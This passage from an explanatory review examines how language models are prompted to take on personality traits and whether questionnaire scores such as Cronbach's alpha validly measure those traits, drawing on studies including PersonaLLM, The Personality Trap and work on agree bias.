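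High-trait prompts produced fewer mismatches, in a different pattern. Kao and Volkova list a worst item in ten cases, and in eight the right answer was to disagree. Llama 3.2, for instance, averaged 4.42 for high agreeableness, but its answer to "Feel little concern for others" didn't match the prompt 83 percent of the time. A tendency to agree with statements, or trouble with negative wording, would explain this pattern better than a tendency to give socially desirable answers. The researchers report only the worst item for each trait, so the total number of mismatches is unknown.

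### Trait or synonym?

The Big Five Inventory includes the item "is talkative", and the shaping prompts also use the adjective "talkative". A model prompted with "I'm very talkative" can give the expected answer by repeating that description. This is the simplest case of the circularity objection, which holds that trait-naming prompts and personality questionnaires express the same content, so a high score shows only that the model recognises synonyms. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) raises a version of this objection, warning that using questionnaires both to induce and to evaluate traits may bias the results.

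The objection applies more to some of the experiments above than to others. GPT-3.5's description of an extravert mentions the life of the party, and the Machine Personality Inventory includes the item "You love large parties". Serapio-García and colleagues chose adjectives to match the facets that their questionnaire measures. TRAIT's researchers added a trait explanation from the Big Five Inventory to their prompts and took the seeds for many of their scenarios from the same inventory.

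Most items do not repeat the prompt's words. The IPIP-NEO consists largely of statements about behavior, and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* gives the example "I get chores done right away", which shares no word with "responsible" or "hardworking". Literal repetition therefore cannot explain most of the answers, but a model can recognise the trait an item measures without shared words. In the TRAIT study, GPT-4 judged whether each IPIP-NEO item indicated a high or low level of its trait. With no examples, it was right about all 120 items in the shorter version and 97.7 percent of those in the longer one. A model that can do this can produce nearly any profile on request by choosing the answers that fit it.

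*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tests how much these cues matter. The researchers rewrote items to remove the trait words, so that "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then compared four models before and after instruction tuning on a questionnaire about values. With the original items, the value that an item targets explained 42 percent of the variation in scores before tuning and 61 percent after. The increase was smaller with the rewritten items for all four models. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that instruction tuning makes models respond more strongly to obvious cues. These models had no assigned trait, and a prompt that names one would presumably make the cues even easier to follow.

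Free-text tests answer the objection better. The party scenario includes no question about whether the writer is outgoing, so matching synonyms would not explain why a model places an introvert in a quiet corner. The status updates provide the same kind of evidence on a much larger scale. Naming a trait changes what a model writes about, even in situations that no questionnaire item describes.

Some of this text still repeats the prompt's wording. GPT-3.5's extravert planned to use its "outgoing personality" at the party, and the portrait contained the word "outgoing". Serapio-García and colleagues chose status updates partly because they expected models to reuse fewer adjectives there. Yet Flan-PaLM's highly agreeable character praised honesty and called its mother the most moral person it knew, and its prompt contained "honest" and "moral". Since Apply Magic Sauce estimates personality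 from the text alone, this repetition could raise its scores. Removing the prompt's adjectives from the posts before scoring them would show the size of any effect.

The scenarios can also reveal the trait being tested. Jiang and colleagues tested extraversion with a party scenario and told the raters which trait to look for. To reduce this risk, *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* instructed the model that wrote its situational questions to avoid words such as "enthusiastic" and "excited".

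Even a perfect free-text test would answer only the narrow form of the objection. It would show that a model can portray in writing what extraverts do, as well as what they say about themselves, but the trait would still come from the prompt. Questionnaire scores and free text can also differ widely, as they did for conscientiousness. The portrait raised GPT-3.5's score to 4.92 out of 5, the second-highest result for any trait, but only 73 percent of raters found the resulting essay more conscientious than the one written with no role. GPT-3.5's response to a suspected gas leak may already have been so sensible that the portrait could improve it little, in which case the extra point on the questionnaire did not correspond to a change in its writing.

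## Role-based prompts that describe a person

A prompt can assign a role without naming any trait, which leaves the model to infer the traits. The prompt may give a biography, an occupation or a demographic group ("You are a retired teacher from Ohio"), or the name of a well-known character such as Sherlock Holmes. Serapio-García and colleagues, for example, used 50 one-line biographies to vary their models' answers.

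A description of a person usually shares fewer words with the questionnaire than a trait name does, so a model cannot do well just by matching synonyms. However, no biography covers everything a questionnaire asks about. The model has to fill the gaps, and it may use its default profile, a reasonable inference or a stereotype about people of a certain age, sex or job. The gaps are smaller for a famous character, because the model's training data probably includes a lot about them. Researchers can also check the model's answers against people's ratings of a famous character, as Sandhan and colleagues did with 32 fictional characters, but a person invented for the prompt has no such ratings.

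### What a short biography leaves open

Consider this made-up biography, which contains no trait words:

> You are 52 and drive a night bus. You have not missed a shift in eleven years. On Sundays you repair old radios in your garage.

| Trait | What the biography suggests | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Probably high, given eleven years without a missed shift | Whether the driver is also tidy and plans ahead |
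| Extraversion | Perhaps low, given night work and a solitary hobby | How the driver behaves in company |
| Openness | Some curiosity about how things work | Any interest in art, travel or abstract ideas |
| Agreeableness | Nothing | How the driver treats passengers and colleagues |
| Neuroticism | Nothing | How much the driver worries, and about what |

The biography makes only conscientiousness reasonably clear. Suppose a model playing this driver scores 4.3 for agreeableness. A researcher could find out where the score came from by giving the model the same items with no role, then with only "You drive a night bus", then with the full biography. If the model also scores 4.3 with no role, it has probably kept its default. If the score changes when the prompt adds only the job, the model is relying on an idea of what bus drivers are like. The biography also does not give the driver's sex,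 and a model that assumes the driver is a man may answer the items about emotions differently from one that assumes a woman.

### PersonaLLM: named traits and an invented life

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the Machine Personality Inventory, combined the two kinds of role prompt in *PersonaLLM*. Their system prompt begins "You are a character who is" and then gives a level for each of the five traits. One character is introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, emotionally stable and open to experience. The traits are explicit, as in Personality Prompting, but the character has no age, job or history, so the model has to invent these when the researchers ask for a story.

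Two levels of five traits make 32 combinations. The researchers created ten personas for each, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each played 320 characters. Every persona first completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory. For each trait, the researchers compared the 160 personas at the high level with the 160 at the low level, using a standard effect size:

Effect size = (difference between the two group means) ÷ (standard deviation within the groups)

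| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 7.81 | 5.47 | 2.86 |
| Agreeableness | 5.93 | 4.22 | 1.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.56 | 4.39 | 1.16 |
| Neuroticism | 1.83 | 5.17 | 1.63 |
| Openness | 2.90 | 6.30 | 2.61 |

These effect sizes are well above 0.8, which psychologists usually call large, partly because the personas within each group were so similar. For the same difference in averages, a smaller standard deviation gives a larger effect size. Llama 2's agreeable personas averaged 4.14 and its antagonistic ones 3.69. The effect size is 1.34, although the gap is less than half a point and the antagonistic personas still described themselves as fairly agreeable.

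The models then wrote an 800-word personal story as each persona, under instructions not to mention the persona's traits. About 97 percent of GPT-3.5's stories still contained explicit trait words, compared with 32 percent of GPT-4's.

The researchers used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as anxiety or achievement, to compare the stories with essays by 2,467 people who had also rated their own personalities. For openness, GPT-4's stories shared 17 of 36 word patterns with the human essays, while GPT-3.5's shared only two. For conscientiousness, GPT-4's stories shared 11 of 31 patterns and GPT-3.5's shared only one. GPT-3.5 came closer to the human essays for extraversion, sharing 16 of 18 patterns compared with GPT-4's 10.

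Some of the differences from the human essays look like stereotypes. For example, conscientious personas wrote more about achievement, but conscientious people did not. The researchers suggest that models portray the strong, typical features of an assigned personality, whereas real people vary more. They also caution that the writing tasks differed, because the human texts were stream-of-consciousness essays.

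### Whether readers recognised the traits

For the human test, the researchers chose one GPT-4 story for each of the 32 combinations, excluding stories that contained the trait words. Five people rated the writer of each story on all five traits. Some raters knew an AI had written the stories and others did not. The table shows how closely their ratings correlated with the personas' questionnaire scores.

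| Trait | Raters not told about the AI | Raters told about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Openness | 0.22 | Not significant |

Individual raters who did not know that an AI wrote the stories identified the assigned trait level correctly 68 percent of the time for extraversion, 51 percent for agreeableness and about 50 percent for the other three traits. A majority vote among the five raters raised accuracy to 84 percent for extraversion and 69 percent for agreeableness. The abstract of the 2024 version reports an accuracy of "up to 80%", which describes the best trait and is well above what individual raters achieved. GPT-4, judging its own stories, was right 97 percent of the time on extraversion but did no better than the human majority on agreeableness.

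Comparing these figures with 50 percent may be slightly unfair to the raters. They answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and a 3 cannot match a character who is either high or low in a trait. If the researchers counted every 3 as an error, someone choosing numbers at random would be right only 40 percent of the time.

Another reason the result for extraversion may be too favorable is that the filter removed stories with words such as "extroverted" but not stories that paraphrased them. In one story that all five raters got right, the narrators describe themselves as "an individual who thrives in the company of others", which reveals the trait almost as directly as a banned word would have.

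Each story also has to convey five traits, and the setting often reveals only one of them. A story by a neurotic persona opens with the narrator alone on a winter night, unable to concentrate on a deadline, and then turns to the pleasures of an art book. Three of the five raters recognised the neuroticism. The opening shows solitude and curiosity more clearly than anxiety.

Raters judged personality less accurately when they knew that an AI had written the stories, and they also found the stories less personal (3.99 out of 5, down from 4.32). The text was the same in both conditions, so the personality that readers perceive depends partly on who they think the author is.

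### Rebuilding a profile from described habits

PersonaLLM gave the model a person's traits and let it invent the details of the person's life. *Is persona enough for personality?* (Ji, Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) instead described the person's habits and tested whether the model could recover the traits. For each of the six HEXACO traits, GPT-3.5 wrote two sentences about the everyday behavior of a high scorer and two about a low scorer. The sentences for low conscientiousness, for example, described someone who avoids difficult tasks and makes impulsive decisions.

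Each persona combined ten of these sentences, covering five of the six HEXACO traits at randomly chosen levels, with one sentence giving age, gender, marital status, number of children and income. The researchers deliberately left out the sixth trait. GPT-3.5 then answered the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire as each of 1,000 personas.

Each persona had five specified traits, for a total of 5,000 trait levels. GPT-3.5 recovered 3,594 of them (71.9 percent). In 99 percent of the errors, a trait specified as low came out high. Traits that the description omitted also tended to come out high.

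The overall figure hides a large difference between high and low traits:

| Level in the description | Number of cases | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,457 | 2,444 | 99.5% |
| Low | 2,543 | 1,150 | 45.2% |

A model that scored high on everything would have been right 49 percent of the time, so 72 percent is only 23 percentage points better.

The scoring rule also contributed to the pattern, because the researchers counted any average above 2.5 as high, although the midpoint is 3. A respondent who chose "neutral" for every item would therefore count as high on all six traits. Some of the apparent bias towards high scores, including those for omitted traits, may be a tendency to give middling answers.

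A description can leave gaps within a trait as well as between traits, which may explain why GPT-3.5 recovered low extraversion in only 3 of 436 cases. The description clearly describes someone who prefers quiet activities alone and feels uncomfortable at large gatherings. But five of the ten HEXACO extraversion items are about cheerfulness and self-esteem, such as whether the respondent feels worthless, and the description does not cover these. If the model scores 2 on each of the five items about company and 4 on each of the others, its average is 3, which the researchers would classify as high.

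The researchers report a similar trend for GPT-4, which they tested on 100 of the personas, but with important differences. GPT-4 recovered low extraversion in 25 of 41 cases and turned high agreeableness into low agreeableness in 32 of 51, the opposite of GPT-3.5's usual error. The description probably caused this reversal, because its first sentence describes a forgiving person and its second says that the same person tends "to hold grudges and be critical". GPT-4 may have interpreted this contradictory description more literally than GPT-3.5 did.

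The background facts also affected the scores. Honesty-humility varied with the number of children, and emotionality with income and gender. Ji, Tang and Kejriwal note that such links are weak in real populations. They report significance levels but not the size or direction of the differences, so we cannot tell how strongly GPT-3.5 relied on these facts. Still, a researcher who adds an income to make a persona more realistic may unintentionally change its personality.

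### What models assume about an unspecified person

Models also fill gaps in the reverse direction, when they receive personality answers and have to describe the person who gave them. *The Personality Trap* tested this with five models. Each model wrote a biography for each of 826 completed Eysenck questionnaires, including the person's gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation, none of which the questionnaire asks about. The answers came from an earlier simulation in which GPT-4o played students, not from real people.

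The researchers then altered the answers to give every person the maximum score for either neuroticism or psychoticism. Psychoticism is Eysenck's term for a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior. The table gives the percentage of biographies in each category. All rows except the last are for the unaltered answers.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
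|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25.7 | 90.8 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| White | 99.0 | 88.6 | 62.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Agnostic | 84.7 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 23.2 | 36.9 |
| Politically progressive | 34.6 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 65.4 | 37.2 |
| Non-binary | 29.2 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Non-binary, with maximum psychoticism | 88.8 | 0.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Given the same questionnaire answers, GPT-3.5 produced a population that was 91 percent female and Llama 3.2 produced one that was entirely male, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The results varied little when the researchers repeated the process ten times. Most of the invented people were about 30 and lived in large American cities, and none was Muslim or Jewish.

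Some shifts exaggerate differences found in research. Women score higher than men on neuroticism on average, and when the researchers maximised that trait, the proportion of women in Claude's biographies rose from 88 to 98 percent. More troublingly, when they maximised psychoticism, most of the people in GPT-4o's and Claude's biographies were non-binary, and more than 90 percent were LGBTQ+. The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they warn that the models may be associating minority identities with a disorder.

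GPT-4o may have been applying a stereotype about unconventional people instead of one about dangerous people. A person scores higher on psychoticism for saying that marriage is old-fashioned, that they would try drugs with strange effects, or that they prefer to go their own way. One of the model's high-psychoticism biographies describes a quiet, honest freelance artist in Portland who rejects traditional expectations, with no hint of aggression. Either stereotype would distort any simulated population built this way.

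*The Personality Trap* also shows that a biography can overlap with the questionnaire. The researchers told the models not to refer to the original questions, but many biographies paraphrased them. For example, a description of someone who "rarely stays in the background during social occasions" closely follows a question about keeping in the background. When the models retook the questionnaire as the people they had described, their average scores were mostly close to the original ones, but this is less impressive if the biographies already contained the answers.

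Extreme personalities were harder to preserve. After the researchers set psychoticism to its maximum of 6, the average retest score was 5.5 for Claude, 4.8 for GPT-4o and 2.8 for Llama 3.2.

A model can write the description of a person as well as answer as that person. In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, De Winter, Driessen and Dodou had GPT-4 write 2,000 personas and then complete questionnaires on the Big Five, sensation seeking and the dark traits for each one. In a design like this, the model's assumptions shape both the descriptions and the answers to any questions the descriptions don't settle.

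### Describing a chatbot instead of a person

A biography gives a chatbot human details, such as a job and hobbies, that have little to do with its work. Dregger and colleagues propose describing the machine's behavior instead. Their Artificial Personality Model has seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness from the Big Five, plus humor, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. They divide these into narrower facets that refer to conversation. For instance, flexibility is how well the system adapts when an interaction changes, which a designer can specify without writing a biography.

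They tested the model in three experiments with 395 participants in total, using a different method to create the personality each time:

1. A chatbot received a trait-naming prompt based on Personality Prompting.
2. Participants clicked through a mock-up with scripted replies, so no language model generated text during the conversation.
3. A chatbot used "personality infusion", a method that separates the content of a reply from the personality in which the chatbot expresses it. The prompt contains a description of the personality model, the chatbot's task, the required output format and the conversation so far.

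The designed personalities significantly affected how satisfied participants were, whether they wanted to keep using the chatbot and how strongly they felt they were dealing with a social being. The researchers also used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer similarly, to check whether participants' ratings of the chatbots followed the seven dimensions. Agreeableness and conscientiousness appeared in part. Extraversion did not appear as a separate dimension, but some new machine-specific dimensions did. In the third experiment, a standard human Big Five questionnaire had poor reliability, and its questions did not form interpretable groups.

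None of the three methods used a biography, so the experiments do not show whether describing a machine's behavior leads to less stereotyping than a biography does. The result for extraversion is still useful to compare with PersonaLLM, where readers recognised that trait best. A story about a human life can show how extraverted someone is through concerts, parties and evenings alone. A chatbot that answers questions has few chances to seek or avoid company, and users may be unable to distinguish its sociability from friendliness or helpfulness.

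## The argument for treating answers as measurements, and whether a model's answers agree with each other

PersonaLLM's readers judged a character's personality from a story. Most studies rely on stated traits instead and treat them as measurements, as a psychologist would with a person's scores. That step depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The model's answers to different items about one trait agree with each other.
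2. Prompts with the same meaning give the same score.
3. The score predicts what the model does outside the questionnaire.
4. There is something definite that the score describes, such as the model itself or a character it plays.

If all four are true, the score measures a trait. Some failures would defeat this conclusion, while others would only narrow it.

| Premise | A failure is fatal if | A failure only limits the claim if |
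|---|---|---|
| Answers agree | Answers about one trait contradict each other in ways that researchers cannot correct | The contradictions come from a steady habit, such as agreeing too much, that researchers can measure and subtract |
| Equivalent prompts give the same score | Rewording the prompt moves scores as much as switching to another model does | The changes are small enough to average out over many wordings |
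| The score predicts behavior | The score predicts nothing outside questionnaires, since a trait is partly a tendency to act | The score predicts behavior in some tasks only |
| The score describes something definite | Nothing stays the same from one prompt to the next | The score describes an assigned character instead of the model |

Ye and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether these tests capture underlying patterns in models or only statistical mimicry. Agreement between a model's answers is easier to check, and psychologists have standard tools for it.

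### Cronbach's alpha

The usual tool is Cronbach's alpha, which compares how much the items vary separately with how much their total varies:

Alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation across respondents. In this made-up example, four people answer three extraversion items. The last item is reverse-keyed, and the table shows its scores after reversal.

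| Respondent | "I am the life of the party" | "I make friends easily" | "I don't talk a lot" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Chloe | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 3 ÷ 2 × (1 − 5.5 ÷ 14.5) = 0.93. The variance of the total score, 14.5, is far larger than the sum of the item variances because people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others.

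Suppose four respondents ignore the content of the items. The first answers 5 to every item, the second 4, the third 2 and the fourth 1. If no items are reverse-keyed, alpha is 1. If the last of the three items is reverse-keyed, and so scored in reverse, the respondents' totals are 11, 10, 8 and 7. The variance of these totals is 2.5, while the item variances add up to 7.5, so alpha is 3 ÷ 2 × (1 − 7.5 ÷ 2.5) = −3. The same meaningless answers can produce a perfect alpha or a very low one, depending on how many items are reverse-keyed.

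Alpha also rises with the number of items. If k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them, alpha is roughly k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r). Sixty items with an average correlation of just 0.08 have an alpha of 0.84, which most psychologists would call good.

Alpha depends only on differences between respondents. If everyone in the table scored one point higher on every item, the group would look more extraverted, but alpha would still be 0.93.

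### Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity

A high alpha does not establish validity, so psychologists look for further evidence. Convergent validity is agreement with another test of the same trait, and discriminant validity is a weaker relationship with tests of different traits. Criterion validity is the expected relationship with something else, such as lower aggression among people who score high on agreeableness.

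Serapio-García and colleagues set a threshold for each check. Alpha and two similar statistics, Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega, all had to reach 0.70. Scores for the same trait on two tests had to correlate at 0.60 or more, and this correlation had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. For criterion validity, the relationships had to run in the same direction as in people and be about as strong.

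### The validation experiment

They applied these checks to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Six were base models and twelve were instruction-tuned. The names of Google's instruction-tuned PaLM models begin with Flan-PaLM.

The checks need many respondents, so the researchers made 1,250 out of each model. They combined 50 short biographies with five phrases that introduce an item, such as "Reflecting on the statement", and five wordings of the answer scale (50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250). Each combination served as one simulated respondent and answered 419 items:

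- the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, the main Big Five test
- the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, the comparison test
- 75 items from 11 scales on related subjects: positive and negative emotion, four forms of aggression, three values (achievement, conformity and security) and two kinds of belief in one's own creativity

The researchers put each item in a separate prompt and collected 523,750 answers per model. They used the same 1,250 combinations for every test, so they could match each simulated respondent's scores across tests.

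The table gives results for eight of the models. The alphas are for the IPIP-NEO, and the last two columns show average correlations between the two Big Five tests.

| Model | Training | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Correlation, same trait | Correlation, different traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
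| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Instruction tuning made the clearest difference. The untuned PaLM 62B answered so inconsistently that its score for a trait on one test was more closely related to its scores for other traits on the second test than to its score for the same trait. Serapio-García and colleagues report reliability in the mid to high 0.90s for the two tuned models of the same size. That holds on average, but Flan-PaLM 62B's alpha for openness was 0.84, which for 60 items means an average correlation between items of only about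 0.08. Among instruction-tuned models from the same family, larger ones generally did better.

The results for PaLM 62B also show why the researchers used three statistics. Judged by omega alone, its answers would have seemed almost perfectly consistent, with values above 0.99 for every trait, but its alpha for conscientiousness was −0.55.

The models were worse at distinguishing between traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for the same trait correlated at 0.84, but its scores for different traits correlated at 0.55, so it failed the discriminant check. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o passed, though their scores for different traits still correlated at about 0.4. A model that sorts its characters mainly into pleasant and unpleasant people would produce this pattern, because the pleasant characters would score high on sociability, kindness, organisation and calmness.

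On the related tests, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security, in line with research on people. Base models mostly failed, but PaLM 62B's agreeableness scores were related to aggression much as they are in people, even though its alpha for agreeableness was below the threshold.

These related tests were also questionnaires, and the same model answered them with the same biographies. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that agreement between questionnaires might come from the shared method, so they added the status updates. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the claim of reliable and valid measurement to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

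### Where the differences between respondents come from

In a study of people, alpha describes differences between people. The 1,250 respondents in this experiment are one model given 1,250 prompts, so the differences come from the prompts. These contain different biographies, such as those of a 32-year-old who lives at home and plays video games all day and a widow who wants to travel the world as a photographer. A high alpha means that when a biography raises the model's answer to one extraversion item, it tends to raise the answers to the others. The model is playing its roles coherently, an ability the base models lacked.

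This ability reveals little about the default profile, because the profile consists only of score levels and alpha does not measure them. One of the tuned PaLM models gave the same answer to two of the items in all 1,250 prompts, and the researchers had to remove those items to calculate its alpha. A model that did this for every item would have the most stable profile possible, but its alpha would be undefined because its answers would have no variance.

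Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the two sources of variation by giving the Big Five Inventory to 11 models in two ways. In one, they changed only the temperature, the random seed and a general system prompt, for 27 combinations. In the other, they assigned 30 different personas. The table shows the mean alpha across all 11 models.

| Trait | Only settings vary | Personas vary | People |
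|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Neuroticism | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Openness | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Personas raised alpha for every trait to almost exactly the human level. Much of the large gap for extraversion comes from a single model, GPT-4o mini, whose answers hardly varied when only the settings changed. The median alpha for extraversion without personas was 0.70, so personas help but are not the only source of agreement between items.

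When only the settings varied from one pair of sessions to the next, openness scores from two sessions with the same settings had a correlation of 0.01. With personas, the correlation was 0.61. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the variation without personas as noise around each model's mean. The items agreed fairly well within a session, but whatever made them rise or fall together did not carry over to the next one. The mean may still be stable, since a model whose openness always lies between 4.5 and 4.6 would also have a correlation near zero if it varied randomly within that range.

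*MindShift* (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from similar figures. It gave models the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, with prompts designed to push their scores in a chosen direction. Most models had alphas of around 0.8, close to those for people, and the paper concluded that the test is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. The results support a narrower conclusion, that the models changed their answers to related items together when a prompt told them to.

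A high alpha can even result from stereotyped answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), on simulated survey respondents, points out that two groups can have the same alpha when one has strongly related items with little variation and the other has loosely related items with a lot. If simulated people match the human alpha through strongly related items that vary little, the model has probably produced stereotypes whose answers to different items rise and fall together. Researchers can check for this by reporting item variances alongside alpha.

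### Reverse-keyed items and the five-factor structure

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues made the main early case against these measurements in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2025. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70B version of Llama 2-Chat.

Their first experiment assigned no personas. The models answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, and the researchers compared them with 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. For each respondent they calculated:

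Agree bias = average score on normally keyed items − average score on reverse-keyed items

They first reversed the scores of the reverse-keyed items, so a respondent who answers according to content should get an agree bias of about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. The human average was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, which was outside the normal human range (p < 0.005). GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people, but this was not statistically significant.

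In the second experiment, each model answered the 60-item BFI-2, a newer version of the Big Five Inventory, as 100 different personas. The researchers then tested whether the answers had the same structure as human answers, which fall into five groups of items that vary together, one for each trait. Within each group, normal and reverse-keyed items move in opposite directions. None of the models' answers formed five clean groups. GPT-4's answers partly separated normal from reverse-keyed items, but the other two models' answers did not.

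Confirmatory factor analysis measures how well a proposed structure fits the answers. In the table, a fit of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. "One factor" means that all the items for a trait reflect a single tendency. "Three facets" means that each trait is divided into three narrower parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. The figures for language models come from the version with a new session for every item.

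| Respondents | Alpha | Fit, one factor | Fit, three facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

All the alphas would normally be acceptable, and GPT-4's is higher than the human figure. But alpha measures reliability only if the items reflect one underlying tendency, and the poor fit suggests that they don't. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should check the structure before they interpret alpha.

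The human answers also miss the 0.95 threshold, so a low fit alone doesn't set the models apart. With one factor, the fit for GPT-4 is nearly as good as the fit for people, but using three facets improves the fit for people and worsens it for every model. The models' answers seem to reflect each trait roughly, without the finer distinctions that people make within it.

Llama 2's alpha is hard to reconcile with its other results. Half of the BFI-2's items are reverse-keyed, so a model that doesn't distinguish them from the others should have a low or negative alpha after reverse-scoring. If the researchers calculated alpha without reverse-scoring, the 0.85 would partly measure Llama 2's tendency to agree with every item. A hundred personas is also a small sample for an analysis of 60 items.

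The researchers also tried to analyse the structure without personas. Even at higher temperatures, the answers varied too little for the calculation.

### How each side can reply

Defenders of the measurements can point to the balance of the IPIP-NEO, in which 40 to 60 percent of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. Indiscriminate agreement would have lowered alpha, as in the example with an alpha of −3, so Flan-PaLM 540B must have responded to the content of the items to reach 0.95 or more on all five traits. All 18 models also received the same biographies, and the base models still failed, so varied prompts are not enough to produce a high alpha.

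The five-factor structure may not fail for every model and test. Sühr and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those for PaLM. The 300-item test may suit language models better, partly because longer tests tend to be more reliable, or PaLM may be better than the models they tested at simulating a range of human personalities. Serapio-García and colleagues consider factor analysis unsuitable for simulated respondents, because reusing 50 biographies does not produce the random variation that the method needs. When they ran it anyway as an exploratory check, more than 72 percent of the items grouped with the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45 percent for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

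Critics can reply that instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions, and every prompt in the validation experiment told the model to match a description. On this view, the difference between base and tuned models reflects how well they follow that instruction. If variation between biographies is too artificial for factor analysis, it is also a doubtful basis for alpha, which assumes a simple factor structure.

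Several of the same critics go further in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025). Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and the critics call it an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured, to interpret a model's results as human-like traits. However, the poor structure of models' answers may be partly due to the test items. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), factor models of human personality fit language models' answers poorly, but adding detailed scenarios to abstract self-descriptions gave more sensible relationships between traits, such as a strong negative relationship between agreeableness and the dark traits.

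The defenders have the stronger argument about roles, because large instruction-tuned models give coherent answers when a prompt describes someone, at least at the level of whole traits. The validation experiment offers almost no evidence about the default profile, and the bias toward agreeing found without personas is evidence against its consistency.

### Models as the respondents

Another way to study default profiles is to treat each model as one respondent and compare many models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) does this with 56 instruction-tuned models and 20,993 people. The models took the IPIP-NEO without a persona, at temperature zero and with a new session for each item.

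The analysis treats every answer as a mixture of the trait, a response bias and random noise. Response bias here means a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. Let N be a respondent's average answer to the normally keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before reversal. On a scale from 1 to 5:

Trait = 3 + (N − R) ÷ 2

Bias = (N + R) ÷ 2 − 3

A model with an N of 4.0 and an R of 3.4 has a trait level of 3.3 and a bias of 0.7, which means it mostly agrees with items regardless of their content.

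If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high N should have a low R. In people, the correlation between N and R was between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. In the models it was between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also agreed more with statements about staying calm. Meyer and colleagues convert each correlation into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

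Share from bias = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

The share was 81 to 90 percent for the models and 9 to 16 percent for people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations remained positive without them. Negative wording wasn't the cause either, since the results barely changed when the researchers left out reverse-keyed items that contained a negation. Some models leaned towards disagreement, so a trained habit of pleasing users cannot explain the whole pattern.

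The researchers then added measures of willingness to take risks and compared 29 scales and tasks. The more reverse-keyed items a scale had, the less the models' answers to its items agreed, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29, compared with −0.41 in people. The models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items. On balanced scales, the agreement between items fell to about zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. A high alpha from a scale with few reverse-keyed items is therefore almost no evidence that a model has a trait.

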